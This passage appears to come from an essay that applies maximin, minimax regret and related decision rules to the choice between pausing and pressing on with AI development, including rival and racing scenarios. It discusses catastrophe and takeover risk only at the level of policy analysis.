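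*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) takes this problem to its extreme. We can never completely rule out extinction, since a change in the vacuum that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might reach us at any moment. Extinction is therefore a possible outcome of every act, so maximin favours whichever act is best if extinction is about to happen. That would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow, which Bostrom considers implausible. Gardiner could dismiss the change in the vacuum as unrealistic, but he could not so easily dismiss a world where alignment is so hard that nothing we do solves it.

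Sunstein's many hazards raise the same difficulty when we put them in a single table. As long as one possible catastrophe remains, eliminating the others doesn't improve the worst case. Under maximin, society therefore has no reason to spend anything on eliminating the others, although it would have to spend everything if it considered each hazard separately. Tokson's support for basic safety requirements on AI developers also fits poorly with strict maximin. Such requirements could make a catastrophe much less likely, but if one is still possible, the worst case is as bad as before.

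One way to break the tie is leximin, which compares the second-worst outcomes. From worst to best, the payoffs are 0, 0 and 100 for pressing on and 0, 90 and 90 for pausing, so leximin favours a pause. Dividing the states more finely doesn't change the result, because pressing on brings 0 in every hard world, while pausing brings 0 only in those where it doesn't lead to a solution.

Another tie-breaker can give the opposite answer. In 1952 the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed considering only acts whose worst case is close to the best attainable one, then choosing the act with the best average under guessed probabilities. In the split table, both acts meet the worst-case requirement. If the hard world is guessed to have a 10 percent probability, two thirds of which belongs to the case that a pause can solve, pressing on has the higher average, by 90 to 87. If the guess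 is raised to 20 percent, pausing has the higher average. The choice therefore still depends on the probability of the hard world, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

Bostrom's alternative, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. In this example it favours pausing whenever the pause has some chance of working, and splitting the hard world makes no difference. But like maximin in the original table, maxipok leaves out the losses from delay, and Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb.

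Leximin helps only if the worst outcomes are exactly tied. Hansson's example of a dying lake, described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same three kinds of state. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, the lake might recover without it, or the lake might die either way. The lake's death counts as −12, and the treatment's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5. If the lake dies either way, treatment brings −17 and doing nothing brings −12. Maximin therefore recommends doing nothing, which Hansson defends as the precautionary choice.

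A failed pause could affect the decision about AI in the same way. If it lowered the payoff in the hopeless state by even 1 point, the worst case would be −1 for pausing and 0 for pressing on, and maximin would recommend pressing on. But a failed pause might be slightly better than no pause, because delaying extinction by ten years would give people up to ten more years of life. If success would bring each of them 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model of survival, those ten years are worth at most 0.7 points on the scale used here. Even that small gain would be enough for maximin to recommend a pause, however large the losses from pausing in the easy world.

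## Minimax regret: choosing by the largest possible mistake

An act's regret in a given state is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff available in that state. Minimax regret picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. It therefore counts a forgone gain as much as a loss of the same size, whereas maximin ignores forgone gains.

In the easy world, pressing on is best, with a value of 100, so pausing has a regret of 10. In the hard world, pausing is best, with a value of 60, so pressing on has a regret of 60.

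| | Regret in the easy world | Regret in the hard world | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pressing on | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Pausing | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret recommends a pause here, as maximin does, but the two rules give different recommendations if delay loses enough points. If it loses 50 points instead of 10, a pause is worth 50 in the easy world and about 33 in the hard one. The largest regret is 50 for pausing and about 33 for pressing on, so minimax regret recommends pressing on, while maximin still recommends a pause. With a rescue chance of two thirds, minimax regret recommends pressing on whenever delay loses more than 40 points.

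Savage proposed the rule in 1951, in a review of Wald's book on statistical decisions. According to Dominitz and Manski, he thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst states. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, preferred the word "loss", because "regret" sounds emotional and suggests that people will eventually find out about their mistake. But if a pause ends well, nobody may ever know whether it was necessary.

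Savage claimed little originality for minimax regret. Wald had stated his own rule, maximin, in terms of payoffs, but in the problems he considered typical, the best available payoff was the same in every world, and the two rules agree when that is true. In the standing table, the best payoff is 100 in one world and 60 in the other, so the rules can disagree.

### Learning from tests

Savage objected to maximin mainly because it can make evidence worthless. He imagined someone who suspects that a ladder is defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is not. Maximin recommends a new ladder no matter how many tests the old one passes, because relying on the tests has a worst case below −1 as long as they could be wrong.

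The same thing happens with safety assessments. Suppose a government can get a free assessment that never raises a false alarm but misses the danger in one hard world out of ten. It could press on if the assessment finds nothing and pause otherwise. In the hard world this policy is worth 54 on average, because it leads to a pause nine times out of ten. Pausing regardless is worth 60 there, so under maximin the government should ignore the assessment.

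Following the assessment has a regret of 6 in the hard world and none in the easy world. Pausing whatever the result has a largest regret of 10, so following the assessment is the minimax regret choice, as it would be for any miss rate below one in six. If the assessment missed the danger in eight hard worlds out of ten, following it would have a regret of 48, and the government should pause whatever the result.

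Minimax regret does not always handle evidence better than maximin. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) disputes Savage's claim that the objection applies only to maximin, and gives an example in which it applies to minimax regret but not to maximin.

A more recent criticism concerns policies chosen before the evidence arrives. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) applies the rule to an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, who told some Saudi men how many other men supported women working outside the home. They recorded which men signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed their wives up, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not receive it. This is fairly good evidence that the information helped, but the minimax-regret policy was to withhold it.

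The policy provides the information only if the informed men who signed up and the uninformed men who did not together make up more than half of the group. Here they were 7 + 15 = 22 out of 46, so the policy withholds it. The policy minimises the largest regret when judged over all the samples that a fair coin might produce, but this sample happened to have many more informed men than uninformed ones. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* recommends waiting for the data, discarding the states that the data make implausible, and minimising regret over the rest. In this subgroup, that means providing the information.

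For AI, waiting for the data can be more cautious than choosing a policy in advance. Suppose the government rules out a state only if the result it saw had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring there. The assessment misses one hard world in ten, so a clean result has a 10 percent chance of occurring in a hard world and does not rule it out. The regrets are still 60 for pressing on and 10 for pausing, so the government pauses. If it had chosen its policy in advance, it would have pressed on after a clean result. Minimax regret does not settle which method to use.

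### The probability that the rule implies

With two acts and two states, minimax regret always gives the same choice as maximising expected value with the two states equally likely. As before, let *c* be what a pause loses in the easy world and *b* what it saves in the hard one, with both positive. The largest regret is *c* for pausing and *b* for pressing on, so pausing minimises the largest regret when *b* is greater than *c*. If each state has a probability of 50 percent, a pause has an expected gain of *b*/2 and an expected loss of *c*/2, so it also has the higher expected value when *b* is greater than *c*.

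The break-even probability *p*\* is *c*/(*c* + *b*), which is below 50 percent exactly when *b* is greater than *c*. Pausing is therefore the minimax regret choice whenever *p*\* is below 50 percent. For *p*\* to be that low, the rescue chance must be above one in nine if delay loses 10 points, and above one in four if it loses 20.

Choosing as if each state had a 50 percent probability is a problem for anyone with good reason to think one state is much more likely. Savage gives the example of an even-money bet for five dollars that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Accepting and refusing have the same largest regret, so the rule recommends tossing a coin. Savage expected his 1950s readers to consider a bet against obsolescence a very sound investment. He concluded that no categorical defence of the rule was possible.

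He still found it acceptable in some circumstances, roughly when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what other acts could lose in states that are at least somewhat credible. A government that pauses can then tell a critic who claims to know that alignment is easy that it can't check the claim, but that its own mistake will be at most 10 points, while the critic's could be 60. The strength of this answer depends on whether 10 points is small, which is as doubtful here as it was under Rawls's conditions.

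A government that knows a range for *p* can use minimax expected regret, a version of the rule that Halpern and Leung (2016) describe in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*. For each act, the government averages the regret over the states, using the probability in the range that makes the average highest. It then picks the act with the lowest result. If *p* lies between *l* and *u*, the result is 60*u* for pressing on and 10(1 − *l*) for pausing.

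| Range for *p* | Pressing on | Pausing | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 to 10% | 6 | 9.9 | Press on |
| 1 to 15% | 9 | 9.9 | Press on |
| 1 to 20% | 12 | 9.9 | Pause |

Minimax expected regret avoids the simple rule's worst result, which is that a committee would pause even if all its members put *p* below 10 percent. It is also a little less cautious than choosing the act with the highest minimum expected value, which would favour a pause when *p* ranges from 1 to 15 percent.

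### Partial restraint

So far the government has had to pause completely or not at all. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who can give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. A planner using maximin still gives everyone the treatment with the better worst case, but one using minimax regret divides the population. Dividing it limits both possible errors, which Manski compares to not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

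Let *x* be the share of caution, from 0 for pressing on to 1 for a full pause, and suppose that payoffs change in proportion to it. The regret is then *cx* in the easy world and *b*(1 − *x*) in the hard one. More caution raises the first and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

*cx* = *b*(1 − *x*), so *x* = *b*/(*b* + *c*).

In the standing table, *x* is 60/70, or 6/7. The regret in either world is *bc*/(*b* + *c*) = 600/70, or about 8.6, compared with 10 for a full pause. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) shows that some mixture of two acts always has a smaller maximum regret than either act alone, as long as each act is better in at least one state.

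The best share of caution is also 1 − *p*\*, so it rises as the break-even probability falls. Once a mixture is possible, the rule corresponds to a probability of *p*\*, here 1/7, rather than 50 percent. At 1/7, pausing and pressing on have the same expected regret of 8.6. At any other probability, one of the two acts has an expected regret below 8.6, so the expected loss from not knowing the true state is greatest at 1/7.

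The calculation works for many medical treatments because, as Manski assumes, treating one patient does not affect the others. If six sevenths of the patients get the better treatment, they benefit whatever happens to the rest. AI development is different because a catastrophe caused by one developer affects everyone. Suppose six of seven equally capable developers pause and the seventh continues at the present pace. In the hard world, the seventh can still cause the catastrophe, so the payoff is about 0 instead of 6/7 × 60 ≈ 51, and the regret is about 60. In the easy world, the seventh provides aligned superintelligence on time. Dividing developers this way therefore has nearly the same payoffs as pressing on.

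Shortening the pause is another form of partial restraint, and its effects may not be proportional either. A pause six sevenths as long would lose about 8.6 points in the easy world. The full pause has a rescue chance of two thirds, and the shorter one would need at least 55 percent for its largest regret to be lower. If the last year of safety research were decisive, the rescue chance could be much lower. But if most of the progress came early, a short pause could do better than the formula implies. For example, a pause half as long with a 60 percent rescue chance would be worth 95 in the easy world and 57 in the hard one, so its largest regret would be only 5.

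A government could also choose at random, pausing with a probability of 6/7. Savage explains that chance devices make such mixtures available for any choice, even between two detective stories in a library. The payoffs are then proportional by definition, but only as averages over the possible draws. Because the government would draw only once, the average offers little reassurance against the 1/7 chance that it would continue at full speed and put all 60 points at risk.

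### How an extra option can reverse the choice

Regret depends on the best available act, so adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the government can also start an all-out race against a rival country. In the easy world, it values winning the race at 200, twice as much as aligned superintelligence at the present pace. In the hard world, it values a catastrophe caused by its own race at −100, which is worse than a catastrophe at the present pace.

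| | Payoff, easy | Payoff, hard | Regret, easy | Regret, hard | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pressing on | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Pausing | 90 | 60 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| All-out race | 200 | −100 | 0 | 160 | 160 |

Adding the race changes the rule's choice from pausing to pressing on, even though the race itself is not chosen and the payoffs of the other two acts have not changed. The race gives both acts a large regret in the easy world, where pausing has slightly more regret than pressing on. Each act's largest regret is now in that world, so the 60 points that pausing saves in the hard world no longer affect the result.

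This reversal happens whenever the race is worth between 150 and 260 in the easy world. Below 150, the rule still recommends a pause, and above 260 it recommends the race. Adding an option can also shift the recommendation towards caution. If the rescue chance is 1/10, pausing yields only 9 in the hard world. The largest regret is then 9 for pressing on and 10 for pausing, so the rule recommends pressing on. If a permanent ban on superintelligence, worth 40 in both worlds, is also available, the largest regret becomes 40 for pressing on, 31 for pausing and 60 for the ban, so the rule recommends a pause.

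The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to such reversals in 1954. He thought that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage compared the reversal to the behavior of a customer who was going to buy chicken or ham but asked for duck on hearing that the butcher also had geese. Maximin never causes this problem, because each act's worst payoff stays the same when other acts are added or removed. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same point about choosing the act with the highest minimum expected value.

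Only some added options can have this effect. According to *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, minimax regret satisfies a weaker principle, under which an added option matters only if it is strictly the best one in some state. A race worth 95 in the easy world and −100 in the hard one would therefore change nothing. Supporters of a policy can still influence the result by exaggerating the best case for an option that nobody intends to choose.

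*Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) defends the rule by arguing that breaking Chernoff's principle does not harm welfare. If the rule recommends a single act, no other available act dominates that act. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that one cannot judge a decision rule by such principles without considering the context of the choice.

Manski's claim is true of the example. Pressing on is not dominated, since it does better than pausing in the easy world and better than the race in the hard one. But this is a weak defence, because pausing is not dominated either, so dominance can't explain why the government should stop favouring a pause once a race becomes possible. Sen's argument about context is more useful where an option provides information. If a rival's proposal for a race revealed that alignment was easier than expected, the government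 would have a good reason to reconsider a pause, but the race in the example provides no information about alignment.

The defence is even weaker if the government can choose by lottery. A lottery with a 10/11 chance of a pause and a 1/11 chance of a race is worth 100 on average in the easy world and about 45 in the hard one, so it dominates pressing on. Minimax regret would then recommend a lottery with a 59 percent chance of a pause and a 41 percent chance of an all-out race, instead of pressing on. Before the race was available, the best lottery gave an 86 percent chance of a pause and a 14 percent chance of pressing on. Adding the race therefore still changes the recommendation, and for the worse if the world is hard.

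Savage saw minimax regret as a rule of thumb for cases in which probabilities are too vague to determine the best act. He said nobody he knew claimed that the rule selected the best act. He also thought it natural for a group to reverse its choice between two options when a third becomes available. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck, because the new option changes how much each member would be giving up.

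The comparison with a committee does not help much here. Suppose half of the government is certain that alignment is easy and the other half is certain that it is hard. Moving from a pause to pressing on reduces the optimists' regret from 110 to 100 and raises the pessimists' from 0 to 60, so the pessimists lose six times as much as the optimists gain. Minimax regret still favors the move because it compares only the largest regret under each option.

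Reversals can also occur over time, as options disappear. Suppose the government presses on because a race is possible, and the rival then gets so far ahead that a race is no longer an option. If the government compares only the acts still available, it will pause, although it has learned nothing about alignment. Halpern and Leung prove that decision makers can avoid such reversals if they receive no new information and continue to include options that are no longer available when calculating regret. But the government would then keep pressing on because racing used to be an option.

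### Splitting the hard world

Minimax regret can also give different answers to two descriptions of the same problem. With a rescue chance of 1/10, the largest regret in the two-state table is 9 for pressing on and 10 for pausing, so the rule narrowly recommends pressing on. Listing the soluble and hopeless hard worlds separately, as in the split table that produced a tie under maximin, gives these regrets:

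| | Regret, easy | Regret, hard but soluble | Regret, hopeless | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pressing on | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Pausing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The rule now recommends a pause by a wide margin, because the chance of rescue no longer appears in the table. It would give the same answer even if that chance were one in a million. Anyone who wants the rule to recommend a pause can therefore list a world in which the pause works, however unlikely.

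Splitting the easy world into seven varieties with the same payoffs doesn't change any of the regrets, but it would change the answer for someone who treated all states as equally likely. Minimax regret is also less sensitive than maximin to small payoff differences in the hopeless world. If a failed pause lowered the payoff there by 1 point, someone using maximin would press on, but the largest regret of pausing would still be 10.

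If the government knows the rescue chance, it can use minimax expected regret to remove the inconsistency. Suppose it knows nothing about *p* but is confident that one hard world in ten is soluble. The expected regret of pressing on is then *p* × 1/10 × 90 = 9*p*, which is at most 9, and the expected regret of pausing is 10(1 − *p*), which is at most 10. Pressing on has the lower maximum, so the government should press on whether it lists two states or three.

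If it knows only a range for the rescue chance, the highest expected regret of pressing on depends on the top of that range. Suppose *p* is between 1 and 20 percent and the rescue chance is between one third and two thirds. The highest expected regret is 0.2 × 2/3 × 90 = 12 for pressing on and 9.9 for pausing, so pausing minimizes the highest expected regret. For the same ranges, choosing the act with the highest minimum expected value meant pressing on. The results differ because that rule uses the lowest rescue chance to evaluate a pause, while minimax expected regret uses the highest to evaluate pressing on.

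## Whether maximin and minimax regret recommend pausing or racing

Maximin and minimax regret both recommend a pause in the standing table. But many people who want to press on would object first to the table, because it leaves out a rival who might win while we wait and assumes that a pause eventually ends. Some people who want a halt would change the table too, because they don't believe in the easy world. Such changes can reverse either rule's recommendation, so much of the dispute is about which states and acts belong in the table.

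### The case for pausing

If, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, the easy world is ruled out, and the only uncertainty is whether a pause would solve the problem. Pressing on is worth 0 either way, while pausing is worth 90 if the problem is soluble and 0 if it is hopeless. Pausing therefore weakly dominates pressing on, which is enough to choose it without using maximin or minimax regret.

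A reckless rival doesn't change this conclusion, because it doesn't matter who wins the race if any winner would die. Yudkowsky's 2023 article *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* calls anyone who talks of an arms race a fool, and urges governments to treat it as a fact of nature that we all live or die as one.

The article also ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and says nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs. Maximin and minimax regret give different recommendations on this policy. Suppose enforcing a worldwide halt might start a nuclear war, a war with survivors is worth 5, and the other payoffs stay as they are in the table. The worst outcome is then worth 5 under enforcement and 0 under pressing on, so maximin recommends enforcement. But if alignment turns out to be easy and enforcement starts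 a war, enforcement has a regret of 95, while pressing on has a regret of at most 60. Minimax regret therefore recommends pressing on, as long as easy alignment is still considered possible.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, accepts that regulation could go too far but considers the stakes of over-regulation minuscule compared with those of under-regulation. Badly designed rules will often just slow AI more than intended, which Grace counts as the same small loss. In the table, a pause then saves far more in the hard world than it loses in the easy one. Minimax regret recommends a pause whenever it saves more than it loses, so the recommendation would hold even if Grace had greatly overstated the difference.

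Grace also thinks there is little risk that a halt would last extremely long. Grace compares this worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again. If the technology is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

### The case for pressing on

Bostrom answers Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligence. He assumes 40 more years of life without it and 1,400 with it, so never building it is worth about 3 points if success is worth 100. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that the odds of superintelligence going well are so bad that even someone who cared only about the sick and dying should prefer other gambles, such as brain preservation. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they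 want to put their families in danger. But the argument for other gambles succeeds against Bostrom's now-or-never model only if the risk from building superintelligence is above 97 percent.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) agrees with Bostrom and doubts that a temporary pause would stay temporary. In this account, AI progress comes from Moore's law, the long-term improvement in computer hardware, and from rising investment, which depends on momentum and market mood. A pause would probably break that momentum and bring an "AI winter", leaving only Moore's law to drive progress.

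This argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one, because improving hardware would keep making the same training run cheaper. For people now alive, though, the difference may not matter much, because at Bostrom's death rate four fifths of them would die during a 64-year AI winter.

Two contributions to a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum give further reasons to expect a pause to go badly. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would confine alignment research to weaker models, make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely, and push AI development into secrecy or into countries with looser rules. Matthew Barnett argued that campaigning for a pause could lead to an indefinite one, which would be much worse than a short pause and would need strong worldwide enforcement. If Belrose's first two points are right, the rescue chance is lower, and a pause could even be harmful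 in the hard world. The table would need new states to include her third point and Barnett's argument.

To illustrate the problem of rivals, the essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines a scare that leads the United States to shut down its AI laboratories. India, China and a few other countries continue, and the United States loses its influence over what happens next. Decker (2026) makes a similar argument about companies in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Safety precautions are expensive, and companies can take them only if they have a lead. If the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up, and Decker expects that this would make the companies take more risks.

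### Adding a reckless rival

The next table adds a state in which a reckless rival wins if we pause. Pressing on is worth 40 in this state, because we might stay ahead but only by taking serious risks. Pausing is worth −10.

| | Easy world | Hard world | Reckless rival | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pressing on | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Pausing | 90 | 60 | −10 | −10 | 50 |

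Maximin now recommends pressing on, because its worst outcome is 0 and the worst outcome of pausing is −10. Minimax regret still recommends a pause, because pausing can turn out at most 50 points worse than pressing on (−10 instead of 40), while pressing on can turn out 60 points worse than pausing, in the hard world.

Maximin changes its recommendation only because the rival's victory is worth less than 0, the value of extinction. Someone might believe this of a permanent tyranny that kept most people in misery. But if the rival's victory were worth 5, the worst payoff would be 5 for pausing and 0 for pressing on, and maximin would recommend a pause again. A government that fears foreign domination therefore can't use maximin to defend racing unless it thinks domination is worse than the death of everyone. If the rival is reckless enough to lose control of its own system, pausing also leads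 to extinction, so both options have a worst payoff of 0 and maximin ranks them equally.

Minimax regret depends on the gap between the two payoffs. It recommends pressing on only if the rival's victory is worth less than −20, or if pressing on is worth more than 50 when the rival is reckless.

Like the 60 in the hard world, the 40 may also depend on an unstated probability. For example, pressing on could have a 45 percent chance of beating the rival safely (worth 100) and a 55 percent chance of losing to it anyway (worth −10). Someone who can't estimate that chance has to list winning and losing the race as separate states. If we would lose, both acts yield −10, so maximin produces a tie. If we would win, pausing has a regret of 110. The largest regret from pressing on is 60, or 90 if we also split the hard world, so minimax regret recommends pressing on. Supporters of a race can therefore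 exploit minimax regret just as supporters of a pause can, by listing a world in which their policy works.

### Adding a pause that never ends

If a pause might never end, each world has to be split by whether the pause ends. In the table below, a permanent pause has a value of 20, on the assumption that life without superintelligence is better than extinction but much worse than success.

| | Easy, pause ends | Easy, pause never ends | Hard, pause ends | Hard, pause never ends |
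|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pressing on | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pausing | 90 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The worst payoff is 20 for pausing and 0 for pressing on, so maximin recommends pausing. The largest regret for pausing is now 80, which we lose if alignment was easy and we never resume. The largest regret for pressing on is only 60, so minimax regret recommends pressing on. The possibility of a rival changed only maximin's recommendation, while the possibility of a permanent pause changes only that of minimax regret.

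Under minimax regret, the case for a pause therefore depends on Grace's view about restarting, unless a permanent pause is worth more than 40. Supporters of a pause could respond by splitting the hard world again, which raises the largest regret of pressing on from 60 to 90. A pause would then be the better choice if a permanent pause were worth more than 10. At Bostrom's 3 points, the rule would still favour pressing on, because its largest regret would be 90, compared with 97 for a pause.

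### Adding a permanent ban

Some governments might prefer never to build superintelligence. If we add a permanent ban, again worth 20 in every state, to the split table, we get these payoffs. Pausing here means a temporary pause.

| | Easy world | Hard, but a pause solves it | Hard, and nothing solves it | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pressing on | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
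| Pausing | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Permanent ban | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Maximin picks the ban, because only the ban avoids catastrophe in the hopeless world. This breaks the tie that the split table produced before, but the ban gives up 70 or 80 points in the other two worlds. Minimax regret picks the temporary pause. Its regret is 10 in the easy world, 0 in the soluble one and 20 in the hopeless one, where the ban would have been better.

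Now suppose that never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction, so that the ban is worth 0. All three acts then have a worst payoff of 0, so they tie under maximin. Each of the other acts weakly dominates the ban, so there is no reason to choose it. The largest regrets become 90 for pressing on, 10 for pausing and 100 for the ban, so minimax regret still recommends the pause.

Maximin recommends the ban whenever it is worth more than 0. A person who accepted Bostrom's estimate of 3 points and used maximin would have to give up superintelligence forever, although Bostrom offers that estimate as a reason to build it. Minimax regret recommends the ban only if it is worth more than 50. Few people who consider only people alive today would value it that highly, but someone who expected humanity to flourish for millions of years without superintelligence might.

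Another of wolajacy's claims is that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. If a moderate risk is 20 percent, taking it has an expected value of 80, so the claim implies only that the ban is worth less than 80. The ban could still be worth 60, in which case minimax regret would recommend it.

The ban's payoff of 20 also assumes that enforcing it does no great harm. If Barnett is right about the powers that enforcement would need, a world government might abuse them. If we added a state of the world in which the ban led to a tyranny worse than extinction, the ban's worst payoff would be negative, and maximin would no longer recommend it. But governments might repeal a ban once they learned how to build superintelligence safely. The ban would then be a long pause, with a payoff above 20 in the easy world.

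### When the rival chooses too

All these tables treat the rival's conduct as a state of nature, but a rival may respond to what we do. *Against racing to AGI* begins with the argument that this makes racing unavoidable. Two countries each choose whether to race. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, although both are better off if neither races than if both do.

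Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the paper, think this picture understates the danger. Besides takeover by a misaligned system, a race could lead to misuse of an aligned one, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, or a gradual transfer of power to AI. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, which makes the race worse but doesn't change anyone's best choice, because 1 is still more than 0.

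A footnote in the paper notes that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would change the payoff ranking. If mutual racing ranks last, below being the only country not to race, racing no longer dominates, and a country using maximin would not race. The paper warns that only the order of its payoffs matters. Minimax regret also requires the sizes of the differences between payoffs, so a ranking is not enough to apply it.

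They also argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races, through cooperation, deterrence and its own restraint. To include this influence, the states of the world should describe how the rival would respond to our choice. Suppose the rival may race regardless, never race, or copy us. For illustration, we treat the revised payoffs as real quantities.

| | Rival races regardless | Rival never races | Rival copies us | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
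|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Racing | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not racing | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Racing no longer dominates, because restraint is better if the rival copies us. Maximin recommends racing, since the worst case is a rival who races regardless, and racing does better against that rival. Minimax regret recommends restraint, since racing against a rival who would have copied our restraint scores 2 points less than restraint would have, while restraint never scores more than 1 point less than racing.

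Winning may also be worth less than advocates of racing assume. They usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this may require a very large lead, which is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or sabotage the data centres that train its successor. If losing the race is less bad than advocates assume, pausing carries less regret in the reckless-rival table.

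### How bad a catastrophe must be for states to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a pause is in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Pausing slows a state down but removes that risk if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so losing is worth 0 if the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*.

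Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

This is less than 0.5 when *C* is more than about 1.6. A state should therefore join a pause if, relative to losing safely, a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

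Pausing is much less attractive if the rival races. It lowers a state's chance of a safe victory from 42.5 to 18 percent but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent, because the rival will probably win and its system is as dangerous as before. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if *C* is above 8.9. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state should do whatever the other does, so both will pause only if each trusts the other to pause.

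The table applies the paper's formulas to equally capable states under the three sets of conditions that Roussel and colleagues plot.

| Conditions | *C* needed if the rival pauses | *C* needed if the rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner gains 70 percent, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If the leader would win 73 percent of the time when both states do the same thing, it should join a mutual pause once *C* is above 0.4, but the laggard should join only once *C* is above 2.8. A mutual pause needs both states, so inequality makes it harder to achieve in this example.

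Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, citing polls, expert statements and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence may instead reflect a belief that catastrophe is more likely, which the model treats separately. If alignment is harder than Roussel and colleagues assume, so that racing carries a 30 percent risk without making a state any faster, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 to 0.3 and from 8.9 to 3.1. But they also assume that a pause removes all the risk, which favours pausing. If it removed only two thirds, and the racer's speed advantage stayed the same, the threshold for joining a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.7.

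These thresholds depend on probabilities, so the model is less helpful to a state that knows only which outcomes are possible. If the rival races, both racing and pausing can end in catastrophe, and maximin produces a tie. Minimax regret also produces a tie, because we might race and cause a catastrophe when pausing would have brought a safe victory, or pause and suffer the rival's catastrophe when racing would have brought a safe victory, and the regret in either case is 1 + *C*. But if the rival is certain to pause, our own pause can't end in catastrophe, and both rules recommend it. A verified agreement can therefore matter even to governments that refuse to estimate probabilities.

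### Whether rivals would notice a pause

AI company leaders often say they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what coordination would require.

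In the model, two firms advance until they choose to stop, and once stopped they cannot restart. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the leading firm has gone. Each firm compares the proportional increase in profit from a further advance with the risk of disaster. If another month of work would raise profits by 3 percent, it is worth a 2 percent risk of disaster but not a 4 percent risk.

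If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but never beyond the point where that gain equals that risk with both firms level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and also prefer to stop. The two limits are the same if a rival's progress cuts a firm's profit by the same proportion whatever the firm's own capability. In that case competition adds no danger, so merging the two firms would not make anyone safer. But their stopping point isn't safe for everyone else, because the firms count a disaster only as lost profit.

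When firms are slow enough to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race forever because neither can expect a prompt response to its own restraint, and disaster is then certain. In a version where each firm suspects that the other may be irrational and never stop, low trust always leads to ruin, moderate trust can lead to ruin or to an immediate stop, and high trust makes ruin unlikely if both firms are in fact rational. Faster detection can do harm at moderate levels of trust, because each firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops itself.

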